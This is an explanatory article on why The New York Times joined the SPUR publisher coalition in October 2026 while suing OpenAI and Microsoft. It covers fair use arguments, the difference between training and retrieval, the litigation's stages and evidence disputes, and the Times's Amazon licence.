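# Why The New York Times joined the SPUR publisher coalition while suing OpenAI

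## What the Times joined in October 2026, and what it was already doing

On 12 October 2026 The New York Times joined the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, or SPUR, a non-profit group of news publishers that writes shared standards for how AI companies use journalism and report on that use. Agence France-Presse, The Economist and The Atlantic joined with it, bringing the coalition to more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). The New York Times was already suing Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement, and licensing its articles to Amazon for use in AI products.

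SPUR's membership total is a poor guide to how many newspapers support it or how much of the world's news they produce. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) counts more than 40 new members that day, including Tobitt's own outlet, Press Gazette. The new members differ widely. *AI doesn't adhere to borders* (Granger, 2026) mentions the Japanese newspaper publishers' association; Blog Preston, a hyperlocal site in the north of England; and a network of 120 community publishers that is listed as a single member.

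Joining SPUR left the Times free to continue its lawsuits, keep Amazon as a customer and sign with other AI companies. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing the coalition's website, that SPUR does not license anything on its members' behalf and that they still make their own deals with AI companies. SPUR develops rules and technical tools, beginning with a standard for the usage records that AI systems send to publishers.

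### How SPUR grew

Five British news organisations founded SPUR: the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph. In an open letter to other media leaders, reprinted in full in InPublishing's *The Guardian joins coalition*, their heads wrote that AI developers had copied journalism "with no common standards to enable permission or payment". They proposed to write such standards and make licensing easier. The founders are competitors, and the Guardian and the Telegraph are on opposite sides of British politics. A non-executive director of Guardian Media Group wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that such collegiality between news operators is rare.

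Accounts of SPUR's launch date differ slightly. The PPA, a British publishers' association and SPUR affiliate, puts the public launch at the end of February 2026, and Tobitt and Reuters also give February. Mediahuis, a Belgium-based publisher that joined the original five as a founding member in the spring, gives March.

SPUR's first large expansion came on 3 June 2026, when it announced 30 new members at the World News Media Congress in Marseille. Nearly 20 were publishers and most of the rest were trade bodies (Tobitt, 2026, *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion*). They included Canadian groups such as The Globe and Mail and Postmedia, and publishers from Switzerland, Finland, Austria and the Netherlands. The French group CMA Media joined as a founding member, a class that pays higher fees and has seats on the board. According to the group's website, SPUR Coalition, it had 36 publishers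 and affiliate organisations after Marseille.

The Associated Press, a news agency, followed within weeks as the first founding member based in the United States. InPublishing's *The Associated Press joins the SPUR Coalition as founding member* gives no exact date, but it mentions a SPUR announcement of 12 June and places the Marseille congress "earlier this month", so the agency must have joined between 12 and 30 June 2026. The AP is mainly a licensing business, as Digiday's *WTF is SPUR's publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* noted, so it also brought long experience of selling journalism to other companies.

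The Times was in Marseille too, though it did not join SPUR there. Its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, opened the congress with a speech in which he called the profession "too fragmented" in its response to AI companies (*New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*). The paper joined SPUR four months later. In the meantime, it signed on to ARIAM, a broader coalition on responsible AI whose other signatories include Disney, the BBC and Adobe. NISO's *Member News & Announcements, July IO 2026* (2026) lists the Times among the first signatories.

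### Training, retrieval and licences

AI companies use news articles in two main ways, and much of the dispute depends on keeping them apart.

Developers build a language model by training it on a very large body of text, which they gather partly with crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their contents. Software splits the text into short units called tokens. The model receives a run of tokens and predicts the next one, and the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model can write fluently and answer many factual questions. It sometimes outputs a passage from its training text word for word, which lawyers in these cases call regurgitation, although it doesn't contain a collection of articles that anyone could open and read. Fine-tuning, a term that appears in SPUR's statements,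 is a later, smaller round of training on selected text.

Retrieval happens when somebody asks a question. Suppose a user wants to know what a city council decided last night. A model whose training ended months ago cannot have learned the answer, so the system around it searches the web, fetches a local newspaper's report (or a copy that the company stored earlier) and places the text next to the user's question. The model writes its answer from that text, but the model itself does not change. Engineers also call this grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation, which court papers shorten to RAG. Recent news is valuable for retrieval because earlier training cannot supply it.

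Companies make the two kinds of copies at different times and for different purposes, and a court could permit one and forbid the other. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked for roughly that result in the OpenAI litigation. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the foundation argued in its brief that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not.

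A licence is permission from a copyright owner to do something that would otherwise infringe the copyright. It is normally a contract stating which works the buyer may use, for what purposes, for how long and at what price. A licence for AI can cover training, retrieval or both. Most AI licences in the news business so far are direct deals between one publisher and one AI company. Under a collective licence, a single body grants permission for many owners on common terms, as music rights societies do for songs played on the radio.

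A court can also infer permission from how an owner behaved, which is called an implied licence. The issue has come up in the Times's case because publishers put their articles on the open web, where crawlers could reach them. The publishers deny that this amounted to consent. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they told the judge that copyright is not an "opt out" regime, and that in any event they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

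### The four fair use factors

Fair use, set out in Section 107 of the US Copyright Act, allows some copying without a licence. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, called the application of fair use to AI training the central issue in dozens of pending lawsuits. A judge decides whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors, which OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists in statutory order.

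1. **The purpose and character of the use.** The judge considers why the defendant copied the work, including whether the use was commercial. Copying counts as "transformative" when it serves a new purpose or adds a new character, and that helps the defendant. OpenAI argues that training is transformative because a model learns patterns from articles and does not republish them. The publishers answer that a chatbot which tells people the news has the same purpose as a newspaper. They also rely on *Warhol*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a portrait of the musician Prince, for the point that a copier needs a justification for borrowing, and say that OpenAI's and Microsoft's own experts admitted that the models could have done without news articles.

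2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a factual report, since nobody can own a fact. This tends to favour a company that copied news. It does not settle the matter, because a reporter's wording and arrangement of the facts still have protection.

3. **The amount the defendant took.** Taking a whole work usually counts against the copier, and the publishers say that OpenAI and Microsoft took articles whole. Judges have sometimes excused complete copying when the purpose required it. The federal appeals court for New York did so in 2015, when it allowed Google to scan entire books for a search tool that showed users only snippets.

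4. **The effect on the market for, or value of, the work.** A publisher can lose money when readers take an AI answer in place of the article, which lawyers call substitution. It might also lose the fee that an AI company would have paid for a licence. Whether a court should count a lost fee of this kind is a matter of real disagreement.

Judges have no formula for combining the four factors, and the statute allows them to consider others. They apply the factors to a particular use, so the Wikimedia Foundation can accept training but object to retrieval without contradicting itself.

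### The lawsuit so far

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York on 27 December 2023. It alleged that they had relied on millions of its articles to build their products and had caused billions of dollars in damages, but it did not name a sum (Bergen, 2023). On 4 April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of its claims and let the main copyright claims proceed. That month a federal panel combined a dozen similar cases and sent them to Stein's court in Manhattan (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). One was a suit over books brought by the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation. Stein dismissed further claims on 6 August 2026. On 4 September OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers each asked for summary judgment, a decision on all or part of a case without a trial, which a judge may give when the material facts are undisputed. Both sides filed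 opposition briefs on 23 October. The publishers' brief was 76 pages long, and PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) puts OpenAI's at 37.

The Times shares this part of the litigation with the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology and entertainment sites. Together, the five are called the News Plaintiffs. They accuse the companies of taking 10.8 million articles, according to a count by PPC Land, a trade site on digital marketing. US law lets some copyright owners claim a set amount for each infringed work, ordinarily at least $750, without proving what they lost. The publishers want the court to count every article separately. If Stein agreed and every article qualified, the minimum would total $8.1 billion. Both conditions are far from certain, but the potential sum helps explain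 why both sides have put so much into the case.

As of early December 2026, Stein had not ruled. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside parties, a sign that many industries expect the decision to affect them. The authors' side finished its written arguments later that month. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) listed the next steps as a hearing, which the court had not yet scheduled, and then a decision. Stein could rule for one side on fair use, decide training and retrieval separately, or leave the facts to a jury if he finds them too contested. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reported in September that any trial would come in 2027. The Times therefore joined SPUR without knowing whether the law would require AI companies to pay it for training, and it still does not know.

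### A lawsuit, a licence and a coalition

Two years after suing OpenAI and Microsoft, the Times brought a second AI lawsuit, against Perplexity, whose answer engine searches the web in response to users' questions and so depends heavily on retrieval. The Times has one AI licence, a May 2025 agreement with Amazon that covers both training and the display of summaries and short excerpts. Lawsuits and licences also coexist elsewhere in the industry. By Tobitt's count, OpenAI has signed about 20 licensing deals with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits. Several of SPUR's founders had AI deals before the Times joined.

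The Times's lawsuit and its Amazon licence have clearer benefits than its membership of SPUR. A court can award the Times damages for past copying, and Amazon pays it for access. SPUR can do neither, and for now AI companies can ignore its standards.

Part of the answer depends on facts and law that publishers, AI companies and the US government dispute. If AI answers seldom replace articles, publishers have less to be paid for. If the law does not protect a market in AI licences, publishers can do little to make an unwilling company buy one. Even a willing buyer can pay by use only if it can measure what it used, and competition law limits how far rival publishers can negotiate such terms together.

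## The Times's case: consent and payment by three routes

Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, the executive in charge of the Times's strategic partnerships, explained its decision to join SPUR in comments that Tobitt quoted in October 2026. She said that protecting intellectual property and advancing technology "can and must co-exist", and that good journalism matters both to democracy and to AI products. She said the Times was joining to develop standards and protections for copyrighted work "that are not unilaterally set by tech platforms".

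The lawsuit contains an example of a standard set by one side, though Grossman-Cohen gave none. In March 2023 OpenAI published the name of the automated agent that would fetch web pages for ChatGPT users. It said the agent would obey robots.txt, a text file in which a website tells automated visitors what they may fetch. A publisher that wanted to refuse had to add two lines to that file. The Times did not block the agent until April 2024. According to PPC Land, OpenAI now argues that it had an implied licence for pages it copied before publishers put up such blocks. OpenAI is therefore treating a publisher's failure to opt out, under a rule OpenAI wrote, as consent. The Times wants the company to ask first and pay for what it uses.

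### Sulzberger's charges

A. G. Sulzberger, the Times's publisher, had made the same demand in Marseille four months earlier, at greater length and more angrily. In *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, he accused AI companies of "a brazen theft of intellectual property". He said they copy news articles without permission or payment, first for training and then "countless times every single day" to answer questions, and that the resulting products take away the readers and revenue that pay for reporting.

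Sulzberger argued that AI companies pay for the engineers, computing equipment and electricity they need, often at extraordinary prices, but mostly take the data they need for free. Private investment in AI in the United States reached nearly $350 billion in 2025, and he estimated that less than half of 1% of that, or under $1.75 billion, goes to the people and companies that create the data. The estimate is rough because he had to base it on the few deals whose size the press has reported, but his point would hold even if the true figure were several times higher. He answered the complaint that licences take too long and cost too much by saying that building a data centre takes longer and costs far more than hiring lawyers to draft a contract.

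This shows that AI companies could afford to pay publishers, but not that they must. Sulzberger also told his audience that the companies were violating "settled law". That overstates the position, because two federal judges in California found in 2025 that training was fair use in the cases before them. According to Axios, the Times replies that the plaintiffs in those cases did not show that AI output competed with their products, and that a New York court should instead follow the Supreme Court and its own appeals court.

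Sulzberger said he does not oppose AI. He told publishers to use it aggressively and said Times staff already do. OpenAI has tried to use this in its defense. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes ChatExplorer, a Times tool that runs on OpenAI's models, and cites the Times's use of the models in advertising campaigns. This evidence does little to weaken the Times's stated position, because a newspaper can use a product and still want its maker to pay for the articles that went into it. It may do more to support OpenAI's argument that the models benefit the public.

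The speech also comes closest to a public statement of the Times's strategy. Sulzberger gave publishers four pieces of advice for dealing with AI companies: defend their rights, sign deals carefully, press legislators for better laws, and join together. He urged them to join together because AI companies spend heavily on lobbying, marketing and political donations, and he thought news publishers could counter them only by working with each other and with other creative industries. He suggested that they sign court briefs, be active in trade associations and study how the music business dealt with Napster, the file-sharing service that let people copy songs for free around 2000. He did not mention SPUR, although it was announcing its expansion at the same congress.

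### The talks before the lawsuit

The Times tried to sell OpenAI a licence before it sued. In its complaint, The New York Times (2026) wrote that it objected after discovering that OpenAI and Microsoft were using its articles, and then spent months trying to reach an agreement. It had made such agreements before, for news products run by Google, Meta and Apple. It said its aims in the talks were to get fair value for its content, support a healthy news industry, and help AI develop responsibly.

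OpenAI describes the end of the talks differently. In a January 2024 blog post, it said the discussions had seemed to be going well as late as 19 December 2023 and concerned the display of Times material in ChatGPT with attribution. It said the lawsuit eight days later came as a surprise. Neither account gives the sums on offer, so an outsider cannot tell whether the two sides were far apart on price or disagreed about something more basic, such as whether OpenAI should pay for training it had already done.

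The Times's complaint points towards the second explanation. In it, the Times reports that the talks failed and then immediately cites the companies' public insistence that training on articles is fair use. A company that believes it may use articles without permission has little reason to offer much for it. Sulzberger warned publishers of the same problem in Marseille, saying that AI companies "have already taken your content and intend to use it regardless".

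Unlike a contract or a voluntary standard, a lawsuit can bind a company that doesn't agree to it. If the Times wins, the court will have established that OpenAI and Microsoft needed permission. It can then award damages for copying done years ago and may order the companies to stop. Other publishers would receive none of the damages, but they would be in a stronger position to negotiate because AI companies would have lost their best reason for refusing to pay.

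The drawback of suing is the expense, which Sulzberger put at more than $20 million over two and a half years, or roughly $8 million a year. He also said that the Times spent over $2 billion in 2025 to produce nearly half a million works, including articles, photographs, videos and podcasts. The lawsuit's annual cost is about 0.4% of that spending. Sulzberger acknowledged that most other publishers cannot afford to go to court.

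### What the News Plaintiffs want the judge to decide

Several other publishers are also suing OpenAI. The plaintiffs known collectively as the Daily News are eight regional newspapers, including the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, The Denver Post and The Orange County Register. Daily News' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) lists the owner of each. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag, Mashable and the games site IGN, sued in April 2025 over content from more than 45 of its properties. The Center for Investigative Reporting is a non-profit that publishes Mother Jones and produces Reveal. The Intercept has only one site. OpenAI counts 19 outlets in all.

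The Times has put forward 6,030,928 articles, published between 1928 and 2024, which make up more than half of the 10.8 million works in dispute. OpenAI contests the total, saying that the publishers' own experts trace only 6.3 million works to its training data and that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million or so. Accepting the lower figure would cut the minimum award from $8.1 billion to about $4.7 billion.

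In their 92-page brief of September 2026, the publishers ask Judge Stein to find OpenAI and Microsoft liable for copying at five stages. In PPC Land's description of the stages, OpenAI first acquired copies of articles and assembled them into datasets, which the companies then used to train models. Their products also fetch articles to help answer a particular question (grounding) and show users text that the publishers say is too close to the original (output). The description of the fifth stage is blacked out in the public version of the brief.

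Because a court judges each use separately, the division lets Stein accept training and still find that OpenAI had no right to obtain certain articles the way it did, or that an answer revealed too much of an article. The publishers also use the later stages to argue that AI products compete with them. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) quotes a passage in which they cite Microsoft's own lead counsel, who said that chatbots are designed to answer a question, whereas a search engine returns links.

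The publishers say OpenAI acquired text by building a dataset called WebText for GPT-2, one of its early models, and a larger version for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They say that from GPT-3 onwards it also used Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of billions of web pages. According to the publishers, they never gave Common Crawl permission to copy their sites, and Common Crawl itself tells users in its terms to respect the terms of the sites in the archive. The Times adds in its complaint that the companies gave its articles "particular emphasis" when they built their models, which it takes as a sign of the articles' value.

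OpenAI also obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which may be more awkward for the company than its other sources. The corpus contains more than 1.8 million articles, covering nearly everything the paper published from January 1987 to 19 June 2007. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies collections of text to researchers, distributed it under a licence that allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development.

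OpenAI's argument about implied consent does not apply to the corpus. That argument concerns web pages that anyone could visit and that a publisher could have blocked. The corpus came with written terms, and the Times had no reason to think that a robots.txt file was relevant to it. OpenAI could reply that it began as a non-profit and that "technology development" is a loose phrase, so much may depend on when it obtained the corpus and how it then used it. A judge could also treat a breach of the licence as separate from fair use.

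### How the publishers match articles to copies

The publishers have to show that the text in a dataset is their article. This is difficult because a crawler may save an article along with menus and advertisements, the software that cleans the page may drop some of the text, and the newspaper may have published a corrected version since. Requiring a perfect match would therefore miss many real copies, but too loose a match would count different newspapers' articles about the same event as copies.

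The Times and the Daily News use two tests together. Their software first removes quoted material and every character that is not a letter, then breaks the article into overlapping runs of three words. For example, "the mayor resigned on Tuesday" contains three runs: "the mayor resigned", "mayor resigned on" and "resigned on Tuesday". At least 80% of the article's runs must also appear in the copy, and the two texts must share an unbroken run of 16 words. Reporters at rival papers often write the same three words, but they very rarely write the same 16 by chance, especially once the software has removed quotations they might share.

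Ziff Davis compares individual words instead. Its experts use a measure they call directional word containment, which is roughly the share of words in one text that also appear in the other. Ziff Davis treats a copy as exact when this share reaches 95%. For a revised version of an article, the share can be as low as 80%, but the texts must also pass a test of Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

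Suppose an article uses 300 different words, the copy uses 400, and 260 appear in both. The copy contains 260 of the article's 300 words, or 87%. Together the texts use 440 different words, so their Jaccard similarity is 260 divided by 440, or 59%, which is above the 50% that Ziff Davis requires. The Jaccard requirement helps exclude very long pages that happen to include most of an article's vocabulary. A page with 5,000 different words would have a Jaccard similarity of only 6% even if it contained all 300 of the article's words.

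The publishers believe OpenAI copied more than these thresholds capture. Since summary judgment requires undisputed facts, they have asked Stein to rule on the clearest matches and leave the rest to a jury.

### Why some claims are against Microsoft alone, for now

At the grounding and output stages, the publishers have asked for judgment only against Microsoft, because they say the two claims against OpenAI are not ready for a decision until Stein rules on a dispute about evidence. On 9 July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled its records, and that request is still pending.

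In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had misled them and the court for two years. OpenAI said in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search its training data, and in May 2025 that it had no system for searching large sets of ChatGPT conversations. In April 2026 the publishers questioned an OpenAI witness under oath again, after the court found that he had been badly prepared for the first session. They say his answers revealed that OpenAI had been running such searches since before any of them sued. They also accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, and of continuing to delete records after the court ordered it to keep them.

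The public version redacts most of the testimony, so readers cannot check how well it supports these charges. Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, said OpenAI had lied to the public and the court, according to *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, a Times article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Times's request for comment, but it has denied wrongdoing in the lawsuits.

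The publishers are waiting to seek judgment on these claims against OpenAI because of the penalty they have requested. They have asked Stein to treat it as established that ChatGPT drew on and reproduced their articles in a "substantial and systematic" way, and to forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise. If he agreed, they would no longer have to prove the facts that OpenAI disputes most. They also want him to bar OpenAI from using a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, in which OpenAI's expert found only 24 word-for-word reproductions of their articles. If they sought judgment now, they would have to argue from a sample that they consider skewed. They have made no such request about Microsoft, so nothing delays the equivalent claims against it. Those claims concern Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, and Bing's search index, which stores and sorts copies of news pages.

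The case against Microsoft has narrowed in another way. Copyright law can hold a company liable for contributing to somebody else's infringement, and the Times had accused Microsoft of doing so by helping with OpenAI's models. In June 2026 the publishers asked to drop some of these claims and rewrite others because of a recent Supreme Court decision, according to Mealey's *News Plaintiffs Ask To Amend Contributory Copyright Claims Against Microsoft* (2026). In August, Stein ruled that it was too late for the Times and the regional papers to allege that Microsoft had been more deeply involved in training, as Whitford reported in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (2026).

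### The Amazon licence

While suing OpenAI over past use of its work, the Times agreed in May 2025 to license its content to Amazon. The agreement lets Amazon use the content to train AI models and show summaries and excerpts in real time in products such as its voice assistant Alexa. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay between $20 million and $25 million a year.

The Times objects to companies that train on its journalism without asking or paying. It does not regard the training as wrong in itself, since it has agreed to let Amazon do it.

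If the reported figure is right, one year of Amazon's payments would cover everything the Times had spent on its lawsuit by June 2026, but only about 1% of the cost of the paper's journalism. In Marseille, Sulzberger doubted that licences or small per-use payments would make up for what publishers lose to AI products. He called such deals reasonable, but urged publishers to ask whether the price came anywhere near fair value and whether they would keep a meaningful say over how a company used their work.

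A contract can also cover things that copyright may not. OpenAI's memorandum quotes a 2025 opinion in which Stein held that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. A company that rewrote the facts of a Times report in its own words could rely on that opinion. Amazon nonetheless agreed to pay for a package that includes summaries. It may have cared more about the excerpts, the training rights or dependable access to new articles. Because one payment covers everything, outsiders cannot tell what the summaries were worth.

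The deal binds only Amazon, so no other company has to pay a similar price. In October 2026, seventeen months after the announcement, the Times still had no second buyer.

### What a shared standard could add

Even with the lawsuit and the Amazon licence, the Times does not know how most AI companies use its articles. The sanctions motion shows how hard it is to find out through a court. The publishers count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences in their dispute with OpenAI over evidence. They say OpenAI's conduct has still kept them from establishing how much of their work it copies, trains on and shows to users.

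SPUR's first standard, which covers usage records, is meant to have AI companies provide such information routinely, without a judge's order. In Marseille, Sulzberger asked legislators to require this kind of openness. SPUR is trying to obtain it by agreement, which could be quicker but works only with willing companies.

The Times could ask for usage records in each licence it signs, and it has more power to insist on them than most publishers. But separate contracts tend to define usage differently. One AI company might count every time its system fetched an article and another only the times an article appeared in an answer, so the Times could not compare their figures. An AI company with 20 publishing partners would not want to build 20 different reports, and would probably offer them all the same one, designed by its own engineers. Grossman-Cohen said the Times wanted to avoid this,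 and a publisher has a better chance of doing so if dozens of others ask for the same records in the same form.

The standard would show a publisher what it had to sell and how much of it a buyer had used, but it would not set a price.

### Stated reasons and inferred ones

The Times has never publicly explained how its membership of SPUR relates to its lawsuit. Grossman-Cohen mentioned neither the suit nor the Amazon licence in her statement. The paper has said that it wants publishers to help write the standards, that technology and copyright can coexist, and, through Sulzberger, that publishers are too weak to face AI companies separately. The argument about usage records in the previous section fits those statements and SPUR's plans, but nobody at the Times has made it in public.

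PPC Land argued in September 2026 that a ruling for OpenAI on both training and grounding would destroy publishers' bargaining position in every licensing negotiation, while a ruling against it would put a floor under prices. This suggests that the Times may have joined SPUR to prepare for either result. If the Times won, many AI companies would suddenly need licences, which would be easier to write with a common way of counting use. If it lost on training but not on grounding, it could still sell access to its articles, and would need to know how often AI companies fetched them. This is a sensible reading of the paper's interests, but it doesn't show what its executives were thinking.

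SPUR sells no licences, so joining it did not give the Times a new sale to cite in court. This weakens the theory that the Times joined to show the court a working market in AI licences, which could help its case because lost licence fees may count against a defendant under the fourth fair use factor. The timing fits the theory, since the Times filed its opposition to OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions 11 days after joining. But the Amazon agreement, which the Times had signed more than a year earlier, is much better evidence of such a market.

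## The AI companies' and US government's case: training needs no licence

OpenAI and Microsoft say they never needed the permission that the Times wants to sell. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) begins its argument with the rule that nobody owns a fact. Its examples include Gustavo Dudamel's appointment as music director of the New York Philharmonic and the battery life of the new iPhone. Under the Supreme Court decisions that OpenAI cites, anyone may use the facts in a copyrighted work as soon as it comes out, however hard the author worked to find them. Newspapers rely on this rule themselves. An hour after a rival publishes a months-long investigation, they can report its findings in their own words.

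The rule doesn't settle the case, because copyright restricts copying, and a computer, unlike a person, has to copy an article to learn facts from it. OpenAI therefore needs fair use to excuse the copies, and it makes separate fair use arguments for training and browsing.

### Why OpenAI says it could train on whole articles

OpenAI relies most heavily on the first fair use factor. OpenAI says that reporters wrote their articles for people to read, whereas it copied them so that a model could write something new. It also says it did not single out news, because it wanted "generalist" models that could switch between many tasks. The Times disputes this, alleging that OpenAI gave Times articles extra emphasis.

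Both California judges who ruled on training in 2025 accepted the core of this argument. One, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". The other, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, saw "no serious question" about the first factor. Microsoft has asked Stein for judgment on every claim the Times and the regional papers have brought against it. It told him that training is "new and different and far beyond any previously existing use or market", according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). Some support comes from outside the industry. Rijo's list of the briefs OpenAI quoted in October includes ones from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the American Library Association.

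OpenAI's account of how it chose its data helps the publishers' *Warhol* argument, because if the company wanted variety and did not care about news in particular, it could have left news out. OpenAI answers by citing *Romanova v. Amilus*, a 2025 decision of the federal appeals court for New York, for the principle that copying can be justified when it gives the public a valuable service without giving it access to the copy. The principle fits training fairly well, since ChatGPT's users never see the training files, but it fits less well where a model's answers closely resemble the articles.

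On the second fair use factor, the nature of the work, OpenAI chose strong examples of purely factual news: sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, and Colorado snow totals for 19 October 2023. They are hardly typical of an archive that also holds reviews, essays and investigations, but the publishers made them relevant by asking for damages on each article. If Stein agreed to that, a valid copyright in the snow totals could earn the same $750 minimum as one in an article that took a year to report.

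To defend copying whole articles, OpenAI relies on *Google Books*, the 2015 decision on Google's book scanning, in which the appeals court gave less weight to how much Google had scanned than to how much the public could see. OpenAI says it designed its models not to display protected text and that they very rarely repeat any. The publishers told the judge that the technology companies want a world in which they can freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Unlike the California rulings, *Google Books* binds Stein, so this objection may not help the publishers much unless they can show that too much of the text reaches users.

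A ruling on training could also decide much of a separate claim about copyright notices. US law forbids intentionally removing such notices with reason to know that this will help or hide infringement. The publishers say OpenAI's software stripped the notices from more than 99% of the articles in the case, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). OpenAI replies that a crawler receives a web page as thousands of lines of code, and that its scripts kept the readable text and dropped the rest, which sometimes included a notice. It adds that if training is fair use, there was no infringement for the removal to help or hide.

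### How ChatGPT browses the web

OpenAI added retrieval to ChatGPT in early 2023 and calls the feature Browse. The process begins with a question, such as when the Museum of Modern Art opens, according to OpenAI's brief and PPC Land's account of the filings.

1. The user types "when does MoMA open today".
2. ChatGPT turns this into a search query and adds context, such as the city and the date.
3. Microsoft's Bing receives the query and returns links with short snippets of text. They come from an index that Microsoft's own crawler, bingbot, has already built.
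4. ChatGPT decides from the snippets which pages look useful and requests those pages from the websites.
5. Browse picks out the relevant part of each page, and the model writes an answer from these excerpts with links to the sources. The user doesn't see the excerpts, and OpenAI says the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in the answer.

OpenAI compares this to sending someone to read fifty sources and report back. It says newspapers report the news and try to engage readers, whereas Browse is "an interactive research tool" that extracts facts. It cites older cases in which courts let a company copy a protected work to reach unprotected material inside it, including a 1992 case about Sega's video games. Stein's earlier ruling on shared facts also helps OpenAI. He applied it to summaries of news articles, as Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*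 (2025) notes.

The publishers reply, as they do on training, that the purpose is the same as a newspaper's. Museum hours are an easy case for OpenAI because few people buy a newspaper to learn them. But its brief also reproduces a real conversation from 26 September 2024, in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would reach land. The landfall time is a fact that anyone may repeat, but the user wanted the news. OpenAI's case is weaker here than on training, and the Wikimedia Foundation accepts its case on training but rejects this part.

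OpenAI says that in more than 96% of the alleged instances of copying by Browse, ChatGPT received only a Bing snippet and never contacted the publisher's site. This narrows the claim against OpenAI but draws attention to Microsoft, which built the index. It also means that blocking OpenAI's agent alone would not have prevented those copies. Microsoft says the publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding". Even if so, they had to find and use both companies' controls to keep their work out of ChatGPT.

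### Silence as consent

If Stein rejects fair use for browsing, OpenAI's fallback is the implied licence. Websites could refuse its browsing agent through robots.txt or with a "hard block", by which a server turns the agent away whether or not it obeys the file. OpenAI announced the agent on 23 March 2023, and Times employees were discussing the announcement by 1 April, according to PPC Land. OpenAI says that the paper took nearly a year to block the agent, and that it could infer consent to whatever Browse copied in the meantime.

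The argument has some precedent, since search engines have copied most of the public web for decades without asking. OpenAI cites trial courts in Nevada and Pennsylvania that found an implied licence where site owners had not opted out. It says the publishers run web scrapers too. It also cites a Reuters Institute finding that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023, which suggests that refusing was not difficult.

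A 2013 decision from Stein's court, in the Associated Press's suit against the news-monitoring service Meltwater, is less helpful to OpenAI. The judge assumed that robots.txt could only let crawlers in or keep them out, without distinguishing between uses. OpenAI calls that assumption incorrect. It now runs separate agents for browsing and for collecting training data, so a publisher can admit one and refuse the other.

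The publishers reply that they did object, and the dates help the Times. After the Times sued in December 2023, OpenAI could hardly have assumed the paper agreed. By OpenAI's own account, the two companies had already been negotiating for months over a licence to show Times material in ChatGPT, and a company that asks to be paid for a use has not obviously agreed to it for free. The implied licence therefore covers at most nine months of the Times's articles, and perhaps none. It could cover more for Ziff Davis, which sued only in 2025.

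OpenAI had built GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 before it announced a web crawler that anyone could block. The publishers suing it also allege that some of the copying was secret. In their updated brief, as summarised by PayAuthors, they say Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the Bing index between 2019 and 2022, in a project code-named Taxi. They say Microsoft then ran a crawler for OpenAI, called Project Mango, and told staff to keep it secret. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who told Greg Brockman, a co-founder, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall".

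OpenAI denies bypassing paywalls. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI told the court in October that the Common Crawl data it used was subject to Common Crawl's robots.txt policy, and that it applied a blocklist to filter the publishers' domains. OpenAI also said it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which is a narrower claim than saying it never trained a model on the corpus. The message to Brockman proves little alone, because an employee may describe a trick that the company never uses. If the evidence about the crawler holds up, it would matter more, because OpenAI's argument about consent depends on publishers having known what was happening and done nothing.

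### "Keep off the grass"

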